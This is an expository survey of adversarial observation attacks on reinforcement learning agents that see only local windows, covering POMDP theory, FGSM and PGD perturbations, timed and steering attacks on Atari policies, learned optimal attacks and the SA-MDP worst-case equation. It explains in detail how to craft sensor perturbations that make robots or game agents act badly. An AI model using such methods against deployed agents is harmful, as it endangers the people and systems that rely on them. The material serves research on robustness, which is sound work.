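# Adversarial attacks on agents that act on partial, local observations

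## What an agent sees, what stays hidden, and what an attacker can change

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to its input, often a very small one, that makes it give a wrong output. Researchers first developed these attacks against image classifiers, where an attack produces one wrong label. When an agent acts in a sequence of steps, each wrong action also changes what it encounters next, so the damage carries into later steps. Many such agents see only a small part of their surroundings. A warehouse robot works from a camera or a few range sensors, and a soldier in a team game sees only what is within a certain distance, without a map of the whole environment in either case. If an attacker tampers with this limited view, the agent has no full picture to check it against, though the attacker often lacks one too.

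Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains most of these agents, divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the full description of everything that bears on what happens next. The agent picks an action $a$, the world moves to a new state, and the agent collects a reward $r$, a number that scores the step. The rule that picks the actions is the policy, written $\pi$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

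$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.95$ a reward twenty steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave the factor a concrete reading: the discounted sum equals what the agent would expect to collect if the run ended after every step with probability $1-\gamma$.

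### The robot and its window

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) put four robots on an 8 by 8 grid where about a tenth of the cells were obstacles. Each robot had 64 steps to reach its goal cell, and at each step it could wait or move one cell up, down, left or right. It saw only a 5 by 5 window centred on itself, with separate layers for obstacles, other robots, and a single marked cell that hinted at the direction of the goal. It therefore received 75 binary values covering at most 25 of the 64 cells. In a corner, only 9 of the window's 25 cells were on the grid.

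The board runs on POGEMA, a software environment for path finding by many robots. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2022) describes the full state as the whole map together with the position and goal of every robot. The window leaves most of this out. It shows the positions of nearby robots but not their goals. When a robot's own goal lies outside the window, the hint marks only a cell on the window's border, so many different goals produce the same hint.

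### The POMDP, belief and memory

The standard model for an agent whose observation does not determine the state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has six components, $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$:

- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
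- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations.
- $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Observations lack this property. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives two reasons: a sensor with limited reach can give the same reading in different states, and a noisy sensor can give different readings in the same state. The robots on the grid have only the first problem, because their sensors make no errors unless an attacker causes them.

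Spaan retells a small problem that shows how much an agent can lose by having no memory. The problem has two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns 1 point, while a second action leaves it in place and loses 1 point. The two actions swap roles between the states. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that could see the state would collect 10 points. An agent that always takes the same action ends up with −8 even if its first move succeeds, because it then stays in the other state and loses a point at every step. Choosing by coin toss gives 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions and collect at least 8.

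Remembering everything soon becomes unwieldy, and an agent that knows $T$ and $O$ does not have to. It can keep a belief $b$, a probability for every possible state, and revise it by Bayes' rule after taking action $a$ and observing $o$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)} .$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four cells, with the goal in cell 3. The other three cells look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the wrong way, and a robot that would run into an end wall stays where it is. The robot starts with belief 1/3 in each of cells 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east, the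 predicted probabilities for the four cells are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It does not see the goal, which rules out cell 3, and rescaling gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, although that cell looks the same as cells 1 and 2.

A correct belief contains all the past information that is relevant to the present state, so an agent that acts on it loses nothing by forgetting the rest. An attacker can make the belief incorrect. If an attacker had suppressed the goal signal while the robot was in cell 3, the same arithmetic would have given that cell probability zero.

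Most learned agents also cannot compute an exact belief, because that requires knowing $T$ and $O$ and keeping a probability for every state. Four robots can stand on an empty 8 by 8 board in more than 15 million ways, even without counting their goals or the possible maps. The usual substitute is a recurrent policy, a neural network with an internal memory vector that it updates at each step from the previous vector and the new observation. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes this vector as an abstraction of the agent's history. It need not equal the belief, because training only rewards summaries that help the agent act well. Policies that use only the latest observation are still fairly common, and Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use history. Ahmed's robots use such memoryless policies, which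 makes them easy to analyse and probably easier to fool.

### Teams, and what training can see

With four robots on the board, the next state depends on all four actions. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended the POMDP to teams as the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. It is written $(I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O)$, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ added. $I$ is the set of agents, and agent $i$ has its own actions $A_i$ and observations $\Omega_i$. $T$ and $R$ now take the joint action $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, $O$ gives the probability of the joint observation, and all agents share one reward. The problem is hard because each policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ may depend only on $h_i$, the agent's own history of observations and actions. Bernstein and colleagues proved that even with two agents the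 finite-horizon problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. In the worst case, solving it exactly most likely takes doubly exponential time, whereas known methods for a single-agent POMDP take exponential time.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives some idea of how much such a team depends on how far its members can see. Two robots moved at random on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles, and a filter offered each robot only actions it could establish as safe from that robot's own observations. Both robots reached their targets in 92.9% of runs when they could see two cells in each direction, in 90.6% when they could see one, and in 29.5% when they could see nothing. In about a third of the runs without sight, the filter could find no safe action to offer. The robots did not collide at any of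 these settings.

Designers usually train a team with more information than its agents will have once deployed. Training usually happens in a simulator, which holds the full state, and centralised training with decentralised execution uses that information. In one common version, a second network, the critic, receives information from the whole team, and sometimes the state itself, and estimates how much reward the team can expect. Those estimates guide the updates to each agent's policy, which takes in only local observations. Designers discard the critic after training. Skrynnik and colleagues built a function into POGEMA that supplies the full state for centralised training.

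The full state is therefore available during training but not after deployment, when a robot has nothing on board to check a false window against. Ahmed's setup is a modest case, since the critic there reads the same window as the policy and the robots share training mainly through a single network. Because they share that network, an attacker who obtains one copy can compute attacks on all four robots.

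### Changing the view and leaving the world alone

An attacker can interfere with an agent at several points. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, split each time step into four moments, at which an attacker may change the state, the observation, the action or the reward. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count five targets and include the policy itself. Dropping a real crate in the aisle changes the state. Drawing a crate into the robot's window is an observation perturbation: the victim receives $\tilde o$ in place of $o$ and chooses its action from $\tilde o$, while the reward and the next state still follow from the true state. (Where the agent would otherwise see everything, the matching model is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP.)

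Suppose robot A stands in row 4, column 4, with its goal four cells to the right in column 8. Robot B is directly behind it in column 3, going the same way, and the row is clear. The attacker writes a false obstacle into A's window at column 5. A policy that has learned to go round walls steps into the next row, passes the false obstacle and comes back, which takes six moves instead of four. If there are real obstacles above and below A, it sees no way round and waits. This also stops B, whose next move leads into A's cell. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) describes a collision rule that keeps robots where they are when their moves would put two of them in one cell, so B stands still for as long as A does, although the attacker hasn't altered B's observations. B's window reaches column 5 and correctly shows the cell as free, but the robots have no way to share what they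 observe.

A solid false wall is a crude change, and most attack studies allow only small ones. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, give two ways to pose the attacker's problem: find the smallest change that alters the network's output, or fix a budget $\epsilon$ and find the change within it that alters the output most. Ahmed uses a budget. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ from the set

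$$\mathcal D(o,\epsilon)=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\; o+\delta \in [0,1]^{75}\},$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ a free cell can read at most 0.2 and an obstacle at least 0.8. That rules out the solid wall in front of robot A. What the attacker can do is spread faint traces of walls, robots and goals over all 75 numbers at once, and rely on the network to react to them. On this particular grid there is an obvious remedy, since rounding every input to 0 or 1 would erase any perturbation with $\epsilon$ below 0.5. Ahmed leaves preprocessing out on purpose, and a camera image, in which the intermediate values carry real information, would not survive such rounding anyway.

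The budget is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, sees and can alter. A white-box attacker has full access to the victim's network, a gray-box attacker has some, and a black-box attacker has none. White-box access matters because the two most common attacks work with the network's own gradients. Let $a^*$ be the action that the policy prefers on the clean window, and let the loss be $\ell = -\log \pi(a^* \mid o+\delta)$, which grows as the policy turns away from $a^*$. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes one step of full size:

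$$\tilde o = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(o + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_o\, \ell)\big).$$

The attacker runs the network on the window, computes how the loss changes with each of the 75 inputs, and shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Clipping then cancels any shift that would push a 0 lower or a 1 higher.

A network does not respond in a straight line, though, so the slope at the clean window may be a poor guide at distance $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent, PGD, measures the slope again as it goes. It starts from a random $\delta_0$ in $\mathcal D$ and repeats

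$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal D}\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(o+\delta_k))\big),$$

where $\Pi_{\mathcal D}$ returns any number that has strayed outside the allowed range to the nearest value within it. Ahmed takes $K = 10$ steps of size $\alpha = 2\epsilon/K$, or 0.04 each at $\epsilon = 0.2$. The result depends on the random start, and a careful test tries several.

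In this form, both methods target only the current step. They push the policy off its preferred action without selecting which action replaces it, so the harm depends on where the robot is. A wrong turn on open floor wastes a couple of moves, while the same turn in a narrow aisle can hold up the team.

### Three meanings of "partial"

Papers on these attacks use "partial" for three separate limits.

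| What is partial | The question | Example on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's sight | How much of the state does the agent observe? | A robot receives 75 numbers about at most 25 of the 64 cells |
| The attacker's sight | How much does the attacker observe? | The attacker reads one robot's window and never the full board |
| The attacker's control | How much of the victim's input can the attacker alter? | The attacker can write only to the obstacle layer, 25 of the 75 numbers |

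The limits on what an attacker sees and what it can change vary independently. Ahmed's attacker computes each perturbation from the robot's own window, without the global state, but may alter all 75 numbers for every robot at every step, within the budget. The attacker in McMahan and colleagues sees the true state and the victim's observation, action and reward, but can make only changes from a permitted set, which may be arbitrary. Because the attacker sees all this, finding the most damaging attack on a fixed memoryless policy is an ordinary, fully observable decision problem, which McMahan and colleagues show it can solve in polynomial time. On the grid, this attacker could wait to insert the false wall until robot B needs to pass through A's cell to reach its goal. An attacker who reads only A's window would not see B's goal, even when B is in view.

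## 2017 to 2019: attacks on whole game screens and the assumptions they made

The first attacks on learned policies targeted agents that played Atari video games. The screen in these games shows almost everything that affects the next few moments of play, and the attacker saw the same screen as the victim, so it did not have to guess at anything out of view. According to Schott and colleagues, Behzadan and Munir showed in 2017 that such agents are vulnerable to attack, and Huang, Papernot and colleagues supported the finding in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). Huang and colleagues noted that Behzadan and Munir had interfered with an agent during its training, whereas their own attack altered only what an already trained policy saw.

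### Attacking every frame

Huang and colleagues trained policies for each of four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms. The deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future reward of every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. TRPO and A3C train a policy that gives each action a probability. All the networks read the last four screen images together, each reduced to 84 by 84 brightness values between 0 and 1. Several images in a row show motion that a single image does not, such as the direction of the ball in Pong.

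The attacker applied FGSM at every step. DQN takes the action it rates highest, so a tiny change to the input nearly always leaves the output the same, and the gradient is zero. To get a usable gradient, Huang and colleagues converted DQN's value estimates into probabilities when they computed the attack, but they left the agent itself unchanged.

With a budget of 0.001, the attack cut scores by half or more for many combinations of game and algorithm. That budget is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so the attacked screen is identical to the original once saved in that format. Such a small change makes the attack impressive but also somewhat artificial, because it works only if the attacker can write decimals directly into the network's input after all rounding.

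Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the sum of all changes to $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, an attack under this kind of limit added a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. For the same $\epsilon$, these concentrated changes lowered scores the most.

An attacker without access to the victim's network could train another policy on the same game, compute perturbations against that policy, and apply them to the victim's input. The victim's scores fell less when the attacker knew less, but in most games they still fell considerably, even when the attacker's policy was trained with a different algorithm.

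### Choosing the moment and the destination

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, objected that an attack on every frame is easy to detect and mostly wasted. In Pong, a wrong move costs nothing while the ball is at the far side of the screen. An episode of $L$ steps offers $2^L$ ways to choose which steps to attack, far too many to search, so they used a rule of thumb. The attacker computes

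$$c(o) = \max_a \pi(a\mid o) - \min_a \pi(a \mid o),$$

the gap between the policy's most and least probable actions, and strikes only when the gap reaches a threshold $\beta$. A wide gap suggests that the choice matters. The attacker then searches for a small perturbation that makes the least probable action the preferred one.

They tested DQN and A3C policies on Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command with a perturbation budget of 0.007. This is nearly two 8-bit brightness levels, so rounding to whole levels would not erase the change. On average, an attacker who altered 25% of the frames did as much damage as one who altered them all. DQN policies were more vulnerable than A3C policies in most games but not in Pong, where Huang and colleagues had found them especially weak. The two groups computed the perturbations differently, which may explain the discrepancy.

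The second tactic, which Lin and colleagues called the enchanting attack, steers the victim toward a chosen game screen. The attacker trains a model that predicts future screens from the present screen and a series of actions. It samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, samples again around those, and repeats. It then perturbs the current frame so that the victim takes the first action of the best plan, and plans again at the next step. For targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the predictions were less accurate. The targets were screens that a random series of actions had reached, so the success rate measures how well the attacker could steer the victim, not how much harm the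 attack did.

Attacks that first learn a thoroughly bad way to play, and then push the victim into it, have since replaced these methods as the stronger test. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second policy to collect as little reward as possible and perturbed the victim's input so that the victim imitated it. Their comparison on DQN players includes a rerun of the 2017 every-frame attack, and gives average scores over five episodes:

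| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | 2017 attack, FGSM | Two-stage attack, FGSM | Two-stage attack, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.007 | 9,402 | 7,380 | 275 | 194 | 14 |
| Pong | 0.004 | 20.5 | 19.9 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 0.012 | 509 | 217 | 80 | 47 | 0 |
| Beam Rider | 0.014 | 2,252 | 976 | 189 | 308 | 7 |

The budgets here limit the combined size of the changes rather than the size of the largest one. At the two highest budgets, random noise alone accounts for more than half of the loss, so the gradient does not cause all of the damage in the 2017 column. The two-stage attack also needs a good optimiser. With a single FGSM step, it does worse than the older attack in Beam Rider, and it has a large advantage only with the ten steps of PGD.

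### What the attacks took for granted

The attacks of 2017 rest on four assumptions:

- The screen shows nearly the whole state.
- The input is large and its values are continuous.
- The attacker reads every frame before altering it.
- A changed action stands for harm done.

None of these assumptions holds well for a robot with a 5 by 5 window. Such a robot is not necessarily safe, but the attacker loses efficiency and a sound way to decide which action to aim for.

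The formulas need no change for partial observations. Schott and colleagues write their whole survey in terms of the POMDP, using observations where the early papers use states, and an attacker can compute a gradient on a local window as easily as on a whole screen. Problems arise when an attack treats the observation as a complete description of the situation. Lin and colleagues explicitly took the observed image to be the state, and counted a luring attack as successful when the final image was close enough to the target image. That test is fair in Pong, but on an empty 8 by 8 board, a robot gets the same obstacle layer in all 16 central cells. An attacker who compared windows could therefore steer the robot to the wrong one of those cells and see little or no difference.

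Seeing only the robot's window also makes the attacker's predictions less reliable. Each time the robot moves one cell, five new cells enter the window, and after five moves in a straight line every cell in it is new. A model that receives only the window cannot reliably predict the new cells, much as the Seaquest model could not reliably predict new enemies. An attacker who has the map already knows what they contain, so this problem would disappear if the attacker could see more, even if the victim's view stayed the same.

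### 28,224 values against 75

The Atari input holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values and the robot's window holds 75. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used a linear model to explain why this should matter. Let the score of some action be $w \cdot x$, where $x$ holds $d$ inputs and $w$ their weights. An attacker who shifts every input by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by

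$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, d,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The budget limits each input separately, so many tiny shifts add up to a large one. If weights were equally large in both cases, the attacker would get 376 times as much out of the Atari input.

That comparison is too generous, because networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights. Suppose instead that every weight has size $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps the length of $w$ at 1. The shift becomes

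$$\epsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \epsilon \sqrt d .$$

This is $168\,\epsilon$ for the Atari input and about $8.7\,\epsilon$ for the window, so the same budget changes the score about 1/19 as much on the window. To match the effect of a budget of 0.001 on the screen, the attacker would need about 0.019 on the window. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also treats high input dimension as a potential cause of adversarial examples in linear classifiers, and adds that a small perturbation is enough to change the classification when $|w \cdot x|$ is much smaller than the length of $w$.

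Two features of the grid can weaken the attack further. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 halves the effect if it cancels half of the intended shifts. The attacker may also be unable to change all 75 values. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) examines how vulnerability changes when the attacker can move the input only within a subspace, and treats this as a separate question from input size. In the linear model, access to $k$ of the $d$ inputs gives a shift of $\epsilon k/\sqrt d$. With access to only the 25 values of the obstacle layer, the shift is $2.9\,\epsilon$ instead of $8.7\,\epsilon$.

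The factor of 19 is a rough guide at best, since neither victim is linear. In the Atari network of Huang and colleagues, each first-layer unit reads 256 values, an 8 by 8 pixel patch from each of the four images, rather than the whole screen. Experiments on images do show the same trend. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 image classifiers on the same pictures at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. As resolution rose, attackers needed a smaller mean squared change per pixel to fool a classifier on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The cause is still unsettled, but it may lie in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and the way image data fill them, or in the design of the networks. Even the smallest of these colour pictures has 12,288 values,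 so the results provide little direct evidence about an input of 75 values.

Attacks have succeeded against agents with small inputs, but with larger budgets than those used on Atari agents. Ahmed ran PGD on the four robots and kept the worst of five random starts. Without an attack, 95.8% of robots reached their goals, compared with 72.5% at a budget of 0.20 and 42.5% at 0.30. Ahmed also reports a much lower worst case of 2.5% over 21 attack settings, and attributes it to one FGSM step at 0.20. That is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% under PGD at the same budget, but in either case the budget is 200 times the 0.001 that halved many Atari scores. Qiaoben and colleagues needed budgets of 0.07 to 0.15 against simulated walking robots, whose input is a short list of body measurements rather than an image. Their two-stage attack cut the average score of the one-legged Hopper from 3,290 to 112.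 These results cannot be compared exactly, because the tasks, the scaling of the inputs and the definitions of the budget differ.

Needing a larger perturbation may not hinder an attacker if nobody is likely to notice it. Huang and colleagues kept perturbations small so that a person looking at the screen would see nothing wrong. Nobody normally looks at the 75 numbers inside a warehouse robot, so an attacker who can change them may have little reason to keep the changes small.

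### Reading every frame

FGSM computes each perturbation from the current input, so the attacker has to read each frame and finish its work before the victim acts. The timed attack perturbs only 25% of frames, but it saves less than three quarters of this work because the attacker must still read every frame to check whether the gap $c(o)$ is wide.

In an Atari game, an attacker who can read the victim's input learns nearly everything about the game. On the board, an attacker who reads only robot A's window must also break into the other robots to learn more. In the early attacks, the victim saw nearly everything, the attacker saw what the victim saw, and the attacker could alter all of it, so there was no need to separate the three senses of "partial".

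That last power includes changing the victim's short record of the past, because the gradient runs over all four stacked images, three of which the victim received at earlier steps. *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* objects that this amounts to modifying the agent's internal representations, and argues that a realistic attacker, even one with full access to the network, should alter only what the environment delivers. In the linear model, an attacker confined to the newest image controls 7,056 values and moves the score by $42\,\epsilon$ instead of $168\,\epsilon$. The paper also found that one constant perturbation, added to every observation, remained effective against agents playing Space Invaders, so an attacker on a full screen may not need to read each frame. Later researchers looked for such universal perturbations on sensors that move with a robot.

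### When a wrong action does no harm

FGSM is designed only to change the agent's action, which is often easy. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) mapped which action a game policy takes as its input moves in the direction of an FGSM perturbation of size 0.001, and found that small movements could change the action drastically. Such a map shows how far the input must move in that direction before the action changes, but not how much the new action would reduce the agent's reward.

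Changing the victim's action can protect the victim. Qiaoben and colleagues give an example on a grid with a good exit worth +1 and a bad exit worth −1. The best and worst routes pass through the same cell, and both go right from it. An attacker that always forces a different action in that cell keeps the victim away from the bad exit. Choosing when to attack does not fully solve this. In their second example, the attacker can leave the victim's action alone or replace it with the one its method produces, but the bad exit lies in another direction. Both examples hold with the whole grid in view, and the remedy in them is for the attacker to learn where the bad exit is.

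When the victim has only a local view, an attacker can no longer judge from the victim's network how much harm a forced action would do. The gap $c(o)$ depends only on the observation, so every state that produces the same window gets the same gap and the same least probable action. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose robot A can go right or up, both ways look clear, and right is slightly shorter. In nine out of ten boards that produce this window, the upper route is open all the way and going up adds two steps. In the tenth, it ends in a dead end just beyond the window, robot B follows A in, and the team loses 40 of its 64 steps. An attacker who sees only the window and forces A upward every time wastes an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 steps per altered frame, while one who sees the whole board would wait for the tenth case and waste 40.

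The policy has learned from all ten cases together, so its mild preference for going right reflects their average, and the timing rule may well skip this window as unimportant. The attack can also backfire, because forcing A upward helps it if another robot is blocking the route on the right, just out of sight.

The attacker needs to know the state, or at least have a reasonable belief about it, to pick a harmful action, and a gradient computed on the victim's partial observation provides neither. In later attacks on teams, the attacker therefore first works out which action by one member would hurt the team, then computes a perturbation that makes that member take it.

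## 2019 to 2021: how a tampered sensor creates hidden state

The 2017 attacks mostly used false inputs to change the victim's next action. In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Russo and Proutiere (2019) instead looked for the false inputs that would minimize the victim's total reward over a whole run. They showed that finding those inputs is itself a reinforcement learning problem. They also pointed out that the victim's task becomes partially observable under attack, even if the victim normally sees the full state.

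### One report, several possible states

One of their examples is a 6 by 6 grid. The agent tries to reach the top-left or bottom-right corner and loses a point for every step. It normally knows which cell it is in. The attacker may report the true cell or one directly next to it, so when the agent is told it is in an interior cell, it could be in any of five cells. The sensor covers everything and makes no errors of its own, but the agent's observation no longer determines the state.

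Let $\nu(s)$ be the state that the attacker reports when the true state is $s$. Russo and Proutiere describe the attacked sensor as part of a POMDP with observation probabilities

$$O(o\mid s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } o=\nu(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the attacker gives the same report in several states, the victim cannot use that report alone to tell those states apart. If every state gets its own false report, a victim that knew $\nu$ could recover the true state from the report. In practice the victim doesn't know $\nu$, so either kind of attack can mislead it.

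### The attacker's own decision problem

Suppose the victim's policy $\pi$ is fixed and has no memory. The world is in state $s$ and the attacker reports $\tilde s$. The victim then takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid\tilde s)$, and the world moves from the true state $s$. Averaging over the victim's possible actions gives the probability of each next state:

$$\hat T(s,\tilde s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,T(s,a,s').$$

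An attacker who wants to minimise the victim's reward collects the negative of that reward, which is on average

$$\hat R(s,\tilde s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,R(s,a).$$

Both quantities depend only on the present state and the present false report. The attacker therefore faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the fully observed counterpart of a POMDP, in which its actions are false states. The victim is part of the attacker's environment. Any method that solves an MDP will find the best attack, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) later trained victims against attackers that learn this way.

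The attacker has to observe the true state at every step, because $s$ appears in both formulas. To compute the attack in advance, it also needs the dynamics $T$, the rewards $R$ and the victim's policy $\pi$. Without them, it can learn an attack by feeding the victim false states over many runs and recording what follows. Russo and Proutiere call these two cases white-box and black-box, using the terms more broadly than usual to cover knowledge of the dynamics as well as the network. Even their black-box attacker reads the true state and the victim's reward.

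Learning is difficult because the attacker must choose among about as many possible reports as there are states. For tasks with continuous inputs, Russo and Proutiere used DDPG, an algorithm that trains a network to output a single continuous action. Their network outputs a perturbation, and a final layer shrinks any perturbation longer than the budget $\epsilon$.

### What the learned attacks achieved

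On the 6 by 6 grid, the best attack could keep the agent from ever finishing from 27 of the 34 starting cells. An adaptation of the 2017 every-frame attack could do this from only 10, and an attack that pushes the agent toward the action with the lowest estimated value could do it from 26. These two simpler attacks tried every permitted report, so poor gradients can't explain why they did worse. They chose each report without accounting for the attack continuing at later steps.

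Russo and Proutiere then attacked policies for three standard control problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The table gives the average share of reward the victim lost at $\epsilon=0.05$, when the attacker was tested on the policy it had trained against. DRQN is a version of DQN with a recurrent layer.

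| Task | Victim | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, discrete actions | DQN | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| MountainCar, discrete actions | DRQN | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| Cartpole | DQN | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| Cartpole | DRQN | 4.7% | 13.8% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | DDPG | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander | DDPG | no loss | 17.9% |

The learned attack did more damage in every row. It does not need access to the victim's network, although access helps. In a separate MountainCar test, the victim scored −103.4 on average without an attack and −163.2 against an attacker that explored at random. When the attacker used the network's gradient to guide its exploration, the score fell to −173.6.

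In Pong, the attacker worked from four numbers for the positions of the ball and the two bats, and could change one of them by one pixel at each step. After 500 episodes of training, it had lowered the victim's score from its usual maximum to close to −20, roughly the worst possible. Unlike the 2017 attack, this one altered only the newest image and used whole-number brightness levels.

### The test of a recurrent policy

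If an attack creates a POMDP, memory should help the victim, since policies for POMDPs generally need it. Russo and Proutiere trained DRQN on the ordinary tasks, without an attacker, and found that it lost less reward than DQN under attack. On MountainCar, DRQN lost 16.8% and DQN lost 49.9%, but a second set of results, which appears to average over all three DQN policies, puts DQN's loss at 28.5%. On Cartpole, DRQN's advantage was under three percentage points. With only one recurrent policy per task, much of the difference could be due to chance.

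The attack may also have been weaker against DRQN. The derivation above assumes a victim without memory, and the attacker's network took only the current state as input. A recurrent victim can respond to the same report differently depending on what it received earlier, so the best attack has to take the victim's memory into account. DRQN's smaller losses are encouraging, but they don't establish how well it would do against the best attack.

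### The SA-MDP and its worst-case equation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized the setting as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. For each true state $s$, an SA-MDP adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of states that the attacker may report. In their experiments, $B(s)$ contains every input that differs from $s$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each value. The attacker picks one member of $B(s)$ using a rule $\nu$ that depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time.

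For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $\tilde V(s)$ be the discounted reward that the victim can expect from state $s$ under the most damaging permitted attack. It satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\tilde V(s')\Big].$$

- The minimum over $\tilde s\in B(s)$ is the attacker's choice of report.
- $\pi(a\mid\tilde s)$ is the probability that the victim takes action $a$ after receiving that report.
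- $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, which depends on the true state.
- $\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\tilde V(s')$ is the discounted value of what follows, with the attack continuing at every later step.

The false state appears only inside $\pi$, because the attack changes only the victim's choice. To solve the equation for a small problem, one can start with any values and repeatedly replace them with the result of evaluating the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the attacker never needs to randomise against a fixed policy.

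### A sensor with two possible reports

In a one-step example, the world is in state 1 with probability 0.8 and in state 2 with probability 0.2. The victim earns a reward of 1 for taking action 1 in state 1 or action 2 in state 2, and nothing otherwise. The attacker sees the true state and may report either one, so $B(s)$ contains both states.

A victim that trusts its sensor earns a reward of 1 without an attack and 0 under attack, because the attacker always reports the wrong state. A victim that ignores the sensor and always takes action 1 earns 0.8 on average, whatever the attacker does.

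No policy can guarantee more than 0.8. Let $x$ be the probability that the victim takes action 1 after a report of state 1, and $y$ the probability that it does so after a report of state 2. In state 1, the attacker sends whichever report makes action 1 less likely. In state 2, it sends the one that makes action 1 more likely. The victim's expected reward is then

$$0.8\min(x,y)+0.2\,(1-\max(x,y))\;\le\;0.2+0.6\min(x,y)\;\le\;0.8,$$

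and it reaches 0.8 only when $x=y=1$, which means that the victim always takes action 1.

With this guarantee, the victim gives up 0.2 whenever the sensor has not been tampered with. If an attacker is present in a fraction $q$ of runs, trusting the sensor yields $1-q$ on average, so ignoring it is better only when $q$ is above 0.2.

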